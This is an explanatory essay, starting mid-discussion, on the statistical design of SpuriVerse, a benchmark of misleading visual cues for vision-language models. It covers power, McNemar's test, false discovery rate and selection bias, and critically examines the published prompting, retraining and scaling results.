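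Zhang (2026) reports similar evidence for images in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, which blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. The same images tended to produce little change across six vision-language models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. If the gaps in SpuriVerse's test had the same correlation, the chance of a false pass would be about 29% for 50% accuracy and 19% for 80%, using a normal approximation. These figures are only an illustration, because sensitivity to blurring is not the same as a gap in accuracy.

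Shared errors also make agreement between models less convincing. If the generator draws the sunshine faintly in several of the umbrella images, all three models may do worse on them. A tester could easily mistake this for three separate confirmations.

The builder can measure the false-positive rate with a *null test*, a comparison in which no true effect exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model for this purpose. For SpuriVerse, the builder would generate a second set of ten cue-absent images from each description and apply the 30-point rule to the two cue-absent sets. Any cue that passes is a false positive, and the share that pass already reflects the errors the models have in common. The extra images would cost about $155.

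### How many images the test needs

Ten images are also too few to detect genuine cues reliably. If the umbrella lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the chance of a gap of three or more images is only 60%. A test on one model would therefore miss this 30-point effect 40% of the time, though tests on the other two models may detect it.

The chance of detecting a true effect is the test's *power*. The usual formula for comparing two accuracies, p₁ without the cue and p₂ with it, gives the number of images needed in each set:

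n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, counting gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 80% to 50%,

n = (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.640)² / 0.09 ≈ 39

Testing all 194 candidates with 39 images per set would have cost about $1,210 instead of $310.

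With more images, the builder also has to decide what the cut-off is for. With 39 images per set, a harmless cue would show a 30-point gap in one model only about 0.5% of the time at 50% accuracy. But a cue with a true effect of exactly 30 points would pass a 30-point cut-off only about half the time, since its measured effect is as likely to fall below 30 as above. The 80% power assumes a lower cut-off, a gap of about nine images (23 points), which is enough to show that the effect is probably not zero.

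A builder who wants to claim that the true effect is *at least* 30 points needs a higher cut-off, such as the 50 points CHIVE uses for true claims. With 30 answers to each version, a true effect of 30 points would measure 50 or more only about 6% of the time.

A failed test doesn't show that any of the 70 rejected cues is harmless. To show that, the builder has to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, say anything under ten points, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If a model is right 80% of the time in both sets, an interval of ten points either side of the estimate requires about 120 images per set.

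Asking about the same image repeatedly is not a substitute for more images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n questions into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + variance of repeated answers / K) / n

K is the number of answers to each question, so raising it shrinks only the second part of the variance. If every level of difficulty is equally common, asking each question twice lowers the total variance by a third, and no amount of repetition can lower it by more than two thirds. Ten images with four answers each therefore give a less precise estimate than 40 images with one answer each. Repetition is enough for CHIVE, which makes claims about one particular prompt, but SpuriVerse needs many scenes because it makes claims about a cue across them.

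### Comparing the same scene with and without the cue

Some of the noise in SpuriVerse's test arises because the two sets show different scenes. One set may happen to include darker beaches or smaller figures. If the builder instead makes each cue-present image by adding an umbrella to one of the cue-absent images, each pair shares its difficulty, and the difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Suppose that a model answers 100 such pairs as follows:

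| | Right with the umbrella | Wrong with the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 48 | 32 |
| **Wrong without it** | 2 | 18 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Only the 34 pairs in which the result changes tell us anything about the umbrella. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses just these pairs. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong when the cue is added, and c the number that go from wrong to right. If the cue has no effect, a changed pair is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. In large samples, the test uses

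z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In this example z is 30 / √34 ≈ 5.1, far beyond the 1.96 that the usual 5% level requires.

For small samples, it is better to count the coin tosses exactly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example close in size to SpuriVerse's test. Of 21 children, two had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight had them afterwards, a rise of 29 points. Seven children had changed in one direction and one in the other. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

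2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 0.070

This exact version of the test is too strict, because with so few pairs the possible p-values are far apart. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split in each direction. Here it gives 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039, so the same data are significant at the 5% level. In the 9,595 situations they examined, the mid-p test never produced more than 5% false positives. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs change, which is safe but will miss more genuine cues.

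Pairing reduces the number of images needed. Let s be the share of pairs in which the result changes and d the effect. The approximate number of pairs for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

With s = 0.34 and d = 0.30, as in the example, this gives 22 pairs. If the two images in each pair had nothing in common, s would be 0.50 and the formula would give 36. Miller derives the same saving for two models that answer the same questions. It grows with the correlation between the two sets of scores:

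paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / n

SpuriVerse's existing images can't provide this benefit. Pairing the first umbrella image with the first image without an umbrella would be arbitrary, since the two share only a description. To get matched pairs, the builder would have to edit each scene, which could again leave seams or damage details.

### Testing many cues at once

Even a sound test produces false positives if a builder runs it often enough. SpuriVerse's final step makes 194 × 3 = 582 comparisons. If no cue had any effect and each comparison had a 5% false-positive rate, we would expect about 29 to look significant.

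The builder could demand much stronger evidence from every cue, but would then lose many genuine ones. A benchmark can tolerate a few false cues if the builder knows roughly how many there are. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false cues among the confirmed ones, and a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 keeps it below a chosen level q:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m cues and sort them from smallest to largest.
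2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m.
3. Confirm the first k cues.

With 194 cues and q = 10%, the builder can confirm 100 cues only if the 100th smallest p-value is at most 100 × 0.10 / 194 ≈ 0.052. Because SpuriVerse takes the best of three models, the builder should first multiply each cue's smallest p-value by three.

The hypothetical umbrella item, on which GPT-4o scores nine out of ten without the cue and five out of ten with it, would fail because ten images per set are too few to confirm a 40-point difference. If the model's 14 right answers were distributed at random among the 20 images, nine or more would land in the cue-absent set 7% of the time. Multiplying this p-value by three gives 0.21, which is above any threshold that this procedure could set at q = 10%.

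The correction must cover every comparison the builder made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas looked at a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Nine ranked models have eight gaps between neighbours but can be paired in 36 ways. After a correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps were no longer significant. Similarly, a correction for SpuriVerse would have to count the 70 cues that failed as well as the 124 that passed. When Ravuru and Srivastava looked for word patterns in MNLI, they corrected for all 516 tests, one for each combination of 172 rules and three labels.

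Replication is simpler and doesn't depend on counting the tests. The builder retests each cue that passed, using new images and the same model. At 50% accuracy, a harmless cue has a 34.5% chance of passing the first round and a 13.2% chance of passing the second, or 4.5% for both. Another round of only ten images would also reject some genuine cues, so it is better to spend the money saved by not retesting rejected cues on a larger second round.

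### Images that decided the selection

SpuriVerse's released test questions use the same cue-present images that were used to choose which cues to keep. A cue was more likely to pass if a model happened to do badly on its ten umbrella images, so the benchmark overrepresents chance failures, which is another case of regression to the mean.

When a harmless cue is confirmed by chance for a model with 50% accuracy, the model has on average got 6.8 images right without the cue and 3.2 with it. The cue appears to lower accuracy by 37 points, and the model appears to be 32% accurate on the released images. On new images, its accuracy would return to 50%.

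Genuine cues also look more harmful than they are. If the true accuracy is 80% without the cue and 50% with it, the cases that pass show an average effect of 43 points instead of 30, and an average accuracy with the cue of 42% instead of 50%. Asking the model again about the same images removes the distortion caused by random answers, but not the distortion caused by unusually hard images.

The penalty falls mainly on the three models used to select the cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked fourth among Yang and colleagues' 15 models on random questions but eleventh on the cue-present images. It may be more easily misled, or many of the cues may have been confirmed using it. GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max ranked third and fifth on the same images, so the penalty can't be overwhelming. Selecting cues with one set of images and releasing another would fix this, and would have cost about $99 for the 124 confirmed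 cues.

### Previewed answers

SpuriVerse's reviewers could see models' answers to one image from each set before they finalised the descriptions, which could also introduce bias. Yang and colleagues intended reviewers to reword a description only when the image didn't match it, and there is no evidence that reviewers reworded descriptions to get a particular result. But a reviewer who has just seen a model answer correctly about an image with an umbrella may find more to criticise in that image.

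Suppose a reviewer keeps regenerating the preview images until the model is right without the umbrella and wrong with it. If those two images stay in the final test, the cue starts with a gap of one correct answer and needs only two more from the other 18 images. If the model is 50% accurate, a harmless cue's chance of passing with that model rises from 13% to 24%.

Fresh images would remove this advantage, but not a bias in the wording of the descriptions. A reviewer might change "a woman holding an umbrella in bright sunshine" to "a woman sheltering under a large umbrella on a sunny day". The new images would tend to show less of the sky, and models would do worse on them for a reason other than the association with rain. Every later set of images from that description would have the same flaw, so replication would seem to confirm the cue. The safest rule is to fix the descriptions and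 approve the images before testing any model on them.

### Three different claims about a cue

A statistically sound test can still test the wrong claim. "The umbrella misled the model" may mean that removing the umbrella would fix this error, that adding an umbrella would create errors in other scenes, or that umbrellas lower accuracy on average. The first is a claim about necessity and the second about sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues applied necessity and sufficiency to correct labels, but both apply equally well to a model's errors.

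The table of 100 paired scenes contains all three quantities, if we assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same image:

- *Necessity:* the model was wrong in 50 scenes with the umbrella, and removing it repaired 32 of them, or 64%.
- *Sufficiency:* the model was right in 80 scenes without the umbrella, and adding it spoiled 32 of them, or 40%.
- *Average effect:* accuracy fell by (32 − 2) / 100, or 30 points.

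*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) also measures the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient. Here that probability is 32%, the share of all scenes in which the model is right without the umbrella and wrong with it.

Two unpaired sets with accuracies of 80% and 50% give only the average effect. The number of scenes per hundred that the umbrella spoils could be anywhere from 30, if it never helps, to 50, if it also repairs 20 errors. Necessity could then be anything from 60% to 100%, and sufficiency anything from 38% to 63%. Each claim needs its own design:

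| Claim | Design that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue repairs this error | Edit the original input, ask many times about each version, and compare with an unrelated edit | Whether the cue causes errors elsewhere |
| Adding the cue creates errors elsewhere | Add the cue to other scenes that the model gets right, and keep the rest fixed | Whether the cue caused the original error |
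| The cue lowers accuracy on average | Compare many images with and without the cue | Which scenes the cue affects |

Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with the misleading parameter names supports the first claim, because they edited the prompt that had produced the error. SpuriVerse's image test doesn't test that claim. It supports the third claim for new scenes that fit one description, and gives some support to the second, because accuracy can't fall unless the answers for some scenes change from right to wrong.

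In the second design, if a tester picks scenes that the model got right once, the model will get some of them wrong on the next attempt even if nobody adds an umbrella, because of regression to the mean. The tester should therefore ask about the unedited scenes again and use those answers as the baseline for the edited ones.

### Two cues that hide each other

A test of necessity can also miss a real cause. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that experiments that change one thing at a time systematically miss causes when more than one is enough to produce the same result, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. Mueller writes about the parts inside a neural network, but cues in a photo raise the same problem.

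The umbrella and the wet pavement in the sunny photo could hide each other in this way. Suppose that a tester makes all four versions and asks about each one 20 times:

| | Wet pavement | Dry pavement |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | 2 of 20 right | 3 of 20 right |
| **No umbrella** | 3 of 20 right | 18 of 20 right |

Removing only the umbrella raises accuracy from 10% to 15%, and so does removing only the water. Gains this small could easily be chance, so each cue looks harmless when tested alone. But removing both raises accuracy to 90%. If the cues worked separately, we would expect a gain of about ten points, so the other 70 come from the way they combine. The measured effect of each cue therefore depends on the order of the edits, and removing the umbrella after the water raises accuracy by 75 points.

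*Adding* the cues one at a time would have revealed the problem. In a scene with neither cue, adding the umbrella alone lowers accuracy from 90% to 15%. SpuriVerse builds its scenes by adding cues, so it can confirm a cue that would seem harmless if tested by removing it from the original photo. But GPT-4o proposed two cues for each error. If a description includes both, the test measures their combined effect, and one of them may contribute nothing.

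Some causes have the opposite pattern and produce a failure only in combination. *VLTest* (2026) looks for failures that need a change to both the image and the text. In one example, a model correctly matched a photo with the caption "Two women play tennis on a blue court". It was still correct when only the shade and texture of the court changed slightly, and when only the caption changed, to "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court". With both changes, the model wrongly reported a mismatch. A test that adds one change at a time would miss this failure, but removing either change from the failing case would correct the error.

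Removing cues only one at a time can therefore miss redundant causes, and adding them only one at a time can miss joint causes. Testing all four versions catches both. An estimate of how two cues combine depends on four accuracies instead of two, so the tester needs about twice as many images of each version to make it as precise as an estimate of a single cue's effect.

A single result can be hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava tested interjections in online comments and found that removing them had a significant effect on BERT only when the edits also removed the other known cues. Removing the interjections alone gave a p-value of 0.068. They may have had little effect of their own, there may have been too few comments to detect an effect, or an insult in the same comment may have been enough to keep the prediction at "toxic". To find out, someone would have to remove the insults first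 and then test the interjections in what was left.

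## What test scores and retraining show

Each of SpuriVerse's 124 cues misled at least one of three models. Yang and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and to test whether a prompt or further training makes a model harder to mislead.

### Scores of fifteen models

The table gives accuracy on the 124 anchor items, the 1,240 cue-present images and 1,240 random questions from the same sources. Guessing would score 40.7%.

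| Model | Anchor items | Cue-present images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
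| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |

None of the 15 models reached the guessing rate on the anchor items, which all come from GPT-4o's errors, but seven reached it on the cue-present images.

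Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the smaller models, did best on the anchor items. (The paper's text lists other models with the top score of 35.0%, but its table lists them at 25% to 33%.) The lead could easily be due to chance, because with 124 items the standard error of such a score is about four points. Llama-3.2-11B's score varied even more between experiments, from 25.3% in this comparison to 35.5% in a test of prompts and 41.6% before retraining, and it was 37.9% in the preprint by Yang and colleagues. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point spread, so something in the set-up probably changed. Gains are therefore meaningful only within a single experiment.

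Models rank similarly on the cue-present images and on ordinary questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so a model's score on these images seems to depend largely on its general ability. Yang and colleagues published no cue-absent scores that would isolate a model's reliance on cues.

Nobody appears to have published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026. Earlier models' scores are a poor guide to how these would do, since the best of the 2026 models solved more than three times as many VisualFLIP pairs as GPT-4o.

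In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) independently tested three smaller models on SpuriVerse and found that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of the questions. A program that always answered B would therefore beat all 15 models on both parts of the benchmark. When they shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 43.4% to 37.5%, while Llama-3.2-11B's stayed just under 40%.

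### Warning the model about cues

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One asked the model to think step by step. The other warned that features of the image might go with some of the options, and asked the model to describe those features and then answer without using them. In each cell below, the three figures are for the plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning and the warning:

| Model | Anchor items | Cue-present images | Ordinary questions |
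|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% → 25% → 42% | 43% → 48% → 58% | 80% → 78% → 79% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35% → 33% → 50% | 30% → 38% → 53% | 70% → 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 38% → 52% | 42% → 49% → 57% | 70% → 75% → 72% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only GPT-4o on the anchor items, although it raised all three models' scores on the cue-present images by five to eight points. The warning helped much more. Part of GPT-4o's gain on the anchor items may come from selection, since the items were chosen from its earlier mistakes, but that can't explain the gains of Llama and Qwen.

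Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, since the best result on the anchor items is only 11 points above guessing. That conclusion is fair, as the models still got about half of the items wrong. But the warning lowered scores on ordinary questions by at most two points, and the models could evidently answer many of the anchor items correctly when told to look past the cue. A failure to see therefore can't fully explain their errors.

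### Retraining on misleading cues

For the retraining experiment, Yang and colleagues divided the cues at random, with 70% for training, 10% for checking progress and 20% for the final test. The test cues, about 25 of them, did not appear in training. They repeated this with five different splits and trained two models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on several kinds of material. The first figure in each cell is for Llama and the second for Qwen:

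| Training material | Unseen anchor items | Unseen cue-present images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% / 35.2% | 39.2% / 41.9% | 73.4% / 81.2% |
| Anchor items (about 87) | 59.2% / 45.6% | 60.5% / 45.1% | 66.5% / 81.4% |
| Cue-present images (about 870) | 80.0% / 78.4% | 79.1% / 75.6% | 56.8% / 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions (about 870) | 48.8% / 34.4% | 51.4% / 38.2% | 71.2% / 79.8% |
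| Cue-present images and ordinary questions | 71.2% / 64.8% | 68.9% / 64.6% | 64.7% / 74.5% |

With 25 anchor items per split, one question is worth four points, and the standard error of an average over five splits is still about four points. The gains from training on cue-present images, 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen, are far too large to be noise. They also carried over from generated images to real photos. (The Yang and colleagues project page gives the improvement as 37.1% to 78.4%, but the first figure belongs to a different model, Qwen-VL-Max. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 35.2%.)

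With this gain, both models got worse on ordinary questions, Llama by 17 points and Qwen by 14. The same amount of training on ordinary questions lowered their scores by only one or two points, so retraining itself did little harm. Adding ordinary questions to the cue-present images roughly halved the loss but also reduced the gain.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the images for some of the training cues with ordinary questions, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The more cues they kept, the better both models did on unseen cues and the worse they did on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied cues help models generalise. But training sets with more cues also had more cue-present images, so either difference could explain the improvement on unseen cues. To separate the two, they could compare 80 cues with ten images each to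 20 cues with 40 images each.

### What the models may have learned

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a general skill. The models appear to have learned to ignore a dominant cue and use the whole scene. On this view, accuracy on ordinary questions fell because some of the models' earlier correct answers had relied on shortcuts.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to reject whatever answer seems most obvious, without analyzing the scene any more carefully. A model can do well on the cue-present training images this way because the answer suggested by the cue is always wrong. The same habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Both explanations predict the gain, the loss and the effect of adding more cues.

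An even simpler habit, choosing B, could account for much of it. SpuriVerse's guessing rate would fit 78 two-option and 46 four-option questions. If B is correct for a quarter of the four-option questions, it must be correct for at least 63 of the two-option ones to reach 60% overall. Some of the two-option questions are probably yes-or-no questions where the cue suggests "yes" and the answer is "no". For example, Ye, Li and colleagues describe a photo in which scaffolding led Qwen to say that some men were assembling parts of a building.

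Suppose that training taught Llama to answer B to every two-option question and changed nothing else. Suppose also that the ordinary questions have the same mix of two and four options, with B correct for half of the two-option ones. Using Llama's original accuracy for the four-option questions, we get

unseen anchor items: (63 + 0.42 × 46) / 124 ≈ 66%

ordinary questions: (39 + 0.73 × 46) / 124 ≈ 59%

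The measured figures were 80.0% and 56.8%. This habit alone could therefore produce nearly two thirds of Llama's gain and most of its loss. The explanation fits Qwen less well, since Qwen did better on both kinds of question than the same calculation predicts. The models probably learned more than a preference for B, but the published description of the training doesn't mention shuffling the options.

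Ye, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-11B on 641 questions from other sources, and its SpuriVerse score rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. With the answer options shuffled, the score rose only from 39.8% to 40.2%.

### Testing items on which the cue is right

The deciding control is to test the retrained models on images in which the cue points to the right answer, such as an umbrella in real rain. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, calls the score on such images *cue-aligned accuracy*. It reports this score alongside worst-group accuracy to check that a correction hasn't turned right answers into wrong ones.

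If the question is "Is it raining?", three kinds of image are enough to tell the explanations apart:

| What the model does | Sun, umbrella | Rain, umbrella | Sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the umbrella | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Goes by the sky | Right | Right | Right |
| Rejects the obvious answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always answers "no" | Right | Wrong | Right |

SpuriVerse contains only the first kind of image, on which the last three models look the same. Yang and colleagues have already made images of the third kind. Adding images of the second kind would cost about $99, plus human checks.

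A real retrained model won't match any row exactly. If it has learned to ignore the umbrella, its accuracy on rainy umbrella photos may drop a little, because the umbrella no longer helps when the rain is hard to see. Its accuracy should then be about the same whether the umbrella suggests the right answer or the wrong one. If its accuracy on rainy umbrella photos falls well below its accuracy on sunny umbrella photos, it has instead learned to treat the umbrella as evidence against rain.

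Researchers should also test the retrained models on the questions without the images. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. If Llama still scored close to 80% on SpuriVerse without the images, it would have learned a pattern in the questions.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

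Two other approaches suggest that models can do well on ordinary questions without shortcuts. If models needed them, every method that removes the shortcuts should lower accuracy on those questions.

Ye, Li and colleagues built a system called VISTA, in which a language model that can't see the image puts questions to a vision-language model that can. The second model answers only simple questions about what is visible, such as how many people there are, and refuses to interpret the scene. After training the language model on the 641 questions, the team compared VISTA with the same vision-language models answering directly:

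| Vision-language model | SpuriVerse (options shuffled) | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5% → 53.8% | 75.3% → 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.8% → 46.5% | 73.3% → 75.2% |

Neither model lost accuracy on SEED-Bench, one of the sources of SpuriVerse's ordinary questions. Splitting the problem into small steps probably contributes more to the gain than the restriction on interpreting does, since Qwen still scored 51.4% without that restriction. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Qwen's score to 47.4%, using the most common of 11 answers.

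The other approach is unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain responses. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces a method of this kind called PURGE. In its most successful version, a program sorts photos by whether they contain an object and whether they contain its usual surroundings. The model then trains on two of the four groups:

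- *Photos to retain* show the object without its usual surroundings. Training keeps the model saying that the object is there.
- *Photos to forget* show the surroundings without the object. Training lowers the probability that the model says the object is there.

Unlike SpuriVerse's cue-present images, this material doesn't reward a model for always giving the same answer. On a test with all four groups, accuracy on the worst group rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models therefore scored at least 59% on every group, including photos that show the object in its usual surroundings, where the cue is right, so neither can have learned to reject the obvious answer every time. Accuracy on those photos could still have fallen, say from 90% to 65%, so separate scores for each group would be more informative.

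PURGE also made LLaVA less likely to report objects that weren't there. When shown an object's usual surroundings without the object, the original LLaVA reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases, and the retrained versions did so in 12% to 23%. On another test of whether objects are present, the share of "yes" answers rose from 37% to 48%, close to the correct 50%, so the improvement probably didn't come from simply saying "no" more often.

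On three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers went from right to wrong after unlearning. This is much smaller than the loss in the SpuriVerse experiment, but those benchmarks mostly test the kind of error that PURGE targets rather than general question answering. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives LLaVA's score on MM-SpuBench as 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another. PURGE has no published results on SpuriVerse.

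### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

A method that does well on one benchmark may do badly on the next. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

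1. *Ordinary training fails.* A model trained in the usual way does much worse on some groups than on others.
2. *The benchmark separates methods.* Different methods get clearly different worst-group accuracies.
3. *Similar benchmarks agree.* Benchmarks on which spurious correlations cause similar difficulty rank the methods in similar ways.

For the third criterion, they needed a measure of that difficulty. They trained one model normally and another with extra weight on the small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. They then compared how well the two predict the correct labels in the worst group:

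K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)]

A large K means that discouraging use of the cue helps a lot, so the cue was a major source of difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was about zero for ImageNetBG, a test of image backgrounds, which failed all three criteria. MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which UNMASK was used to look for cues, failed the third criterion.

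Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. Following this advice gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, but usually by a point or less. Their criteria seem more useful than this procedure.

SpuriVerse loosely meets the first criterion, because its builders selected items that models failed. On the second, the cue-present images separate models fairly well, with scores from 24% to 50%, but the small set of anchor items does not. It is doubtful that SpuriVerse meets the third, because the rank correlation between the 15 models' scores on the anchor items and on the cue-present images is only 0.38, even though both sets share the same questions and cues. Leaving out GPT-4o, whose score on the anchor items selection lowers most, raises the correlation to 0.60.

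Comparisons of correction methods also depend on how the cues are identified. Delzer and Bender tested several methods twice, first with true group labels and then with labels from a tool that infers the groups from a model's behaviour. In some cases, one method's results differed by more than ten points between the two tests. A ranking based on true labels may therefore not hold for data in which nobody has labelled the cues.

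### Larger models and better data

Since larger models generally score higher on ordinary tests, we might hope that they also rely less on misleading cues. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 models like CLIP. They used ImageNet for general ability, CelebA for a single cue, and UrbanCars for two cues at once. In UrbanCars, a model has to tell city cars from country cars, while the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may suggest the wrong answer. These are the rank correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and with worst-group accuracy on the other two:

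| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

They also made 26 comparisons in which only model size changed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did worse by 4.2 points on average, but it did better in some comparisons, and some of the changes were very large. In one model family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew.

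In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues pointed to the right answer and 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong one. Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps only when the context is reliable. The SpuriVerse retraining experiment did not compare images with helpful cues to images with misleading ones.

The evidence on data quality is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. Models trained on two datasets of similar size differed by 25 points on UrbanCars, which they attribute to careful selection of the training data. But the models also had different designs. In their other results, models trained on filtered and unfiltered data from the same source both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on filtered data scored 23 points higher on ImageNet.

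The results show that a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence of robustness. Among models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 31% to 86%. The study's models all match images to phrases instead of generating answers, and the largest had 3.6 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results whether today's much larger chat models are easier or harder to mislead.

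### From a score to a model in use

A SpuriVerse score doesn't tell a company how often its model will go wrong. The builders chose items because cues had caused errors, not because such cues are common, and each of the 124 cues counts equally whether people encounter it daily or once in a lifetime. If r is the share of real questions that contain a misleading cue,

accuracy in use = (1 − r) × accuracy on ordinary questions + r × accuracy with a misleading cue

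We can use this to work out when each of the changes above would be worthwhile. A change that gains accuracy on misleading items and loses it on ordinary ones breaks even when

r = loss / (gain + loss)

Taking the anchor items as the misleading ones, we get:

| Change | Gain on anchor items | Loss on ordinary questions | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on cue-present images | 38.4 points | 16.6 points | 30% |
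| Qwen, trained on cue-present images | 43.2 points | 14.0 points | 24% |
| Llama, trained on the mixed set | 29.6 points | 8.7 points | 23% |
| Qwen, trained on the mixed set | 29.6 points | 6.7 points | 19% |
| GPT-4o, warned about cues | 25.8 points | 1.9 points | 7% |

Retraining Llama on images with the cue present would raise its overall accuracy only if at least three in ten questions contained a misleading cue. The true share is unknown. Yang and colleagues' 124 cases are 0.2% of the questions they started with, but that figure leaves out cues that didn't mislead GPT-4o and cues that the later steps missed. Retraining would be worthwhile at a lower share if errors caused by cues did more harm than other errors, as they might in a medical system that judges an X-ray by the type of scanner.

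A company may also have a problem other than spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues give the example of Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on photos from outside the West, but K for this dataset is low, so training methods designed for spurious correlations may do little to help.

A score can still support narrower claims. If a model repeatedly fails the umbrella items even when the answer options are shuffled, but gets the cue-absent versions right, umbrellas mislead it in scenes like those. If a new version does much worse than the old one on the same cue-present images, its developers have a reason to investigate. A high score is weaker evidence, especially if the model was trained on similar items.

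To estimate how often misleading cues cause errors in use, the company has to start from its own data. It could draw 1,000 random questions from its users and have people mark those in which a cue suggests a wrong answer. If they mark 30, the share is about 3%, give or take one point. The company could then edit the cue in each of the 30 and measure how many errors the cues cause.
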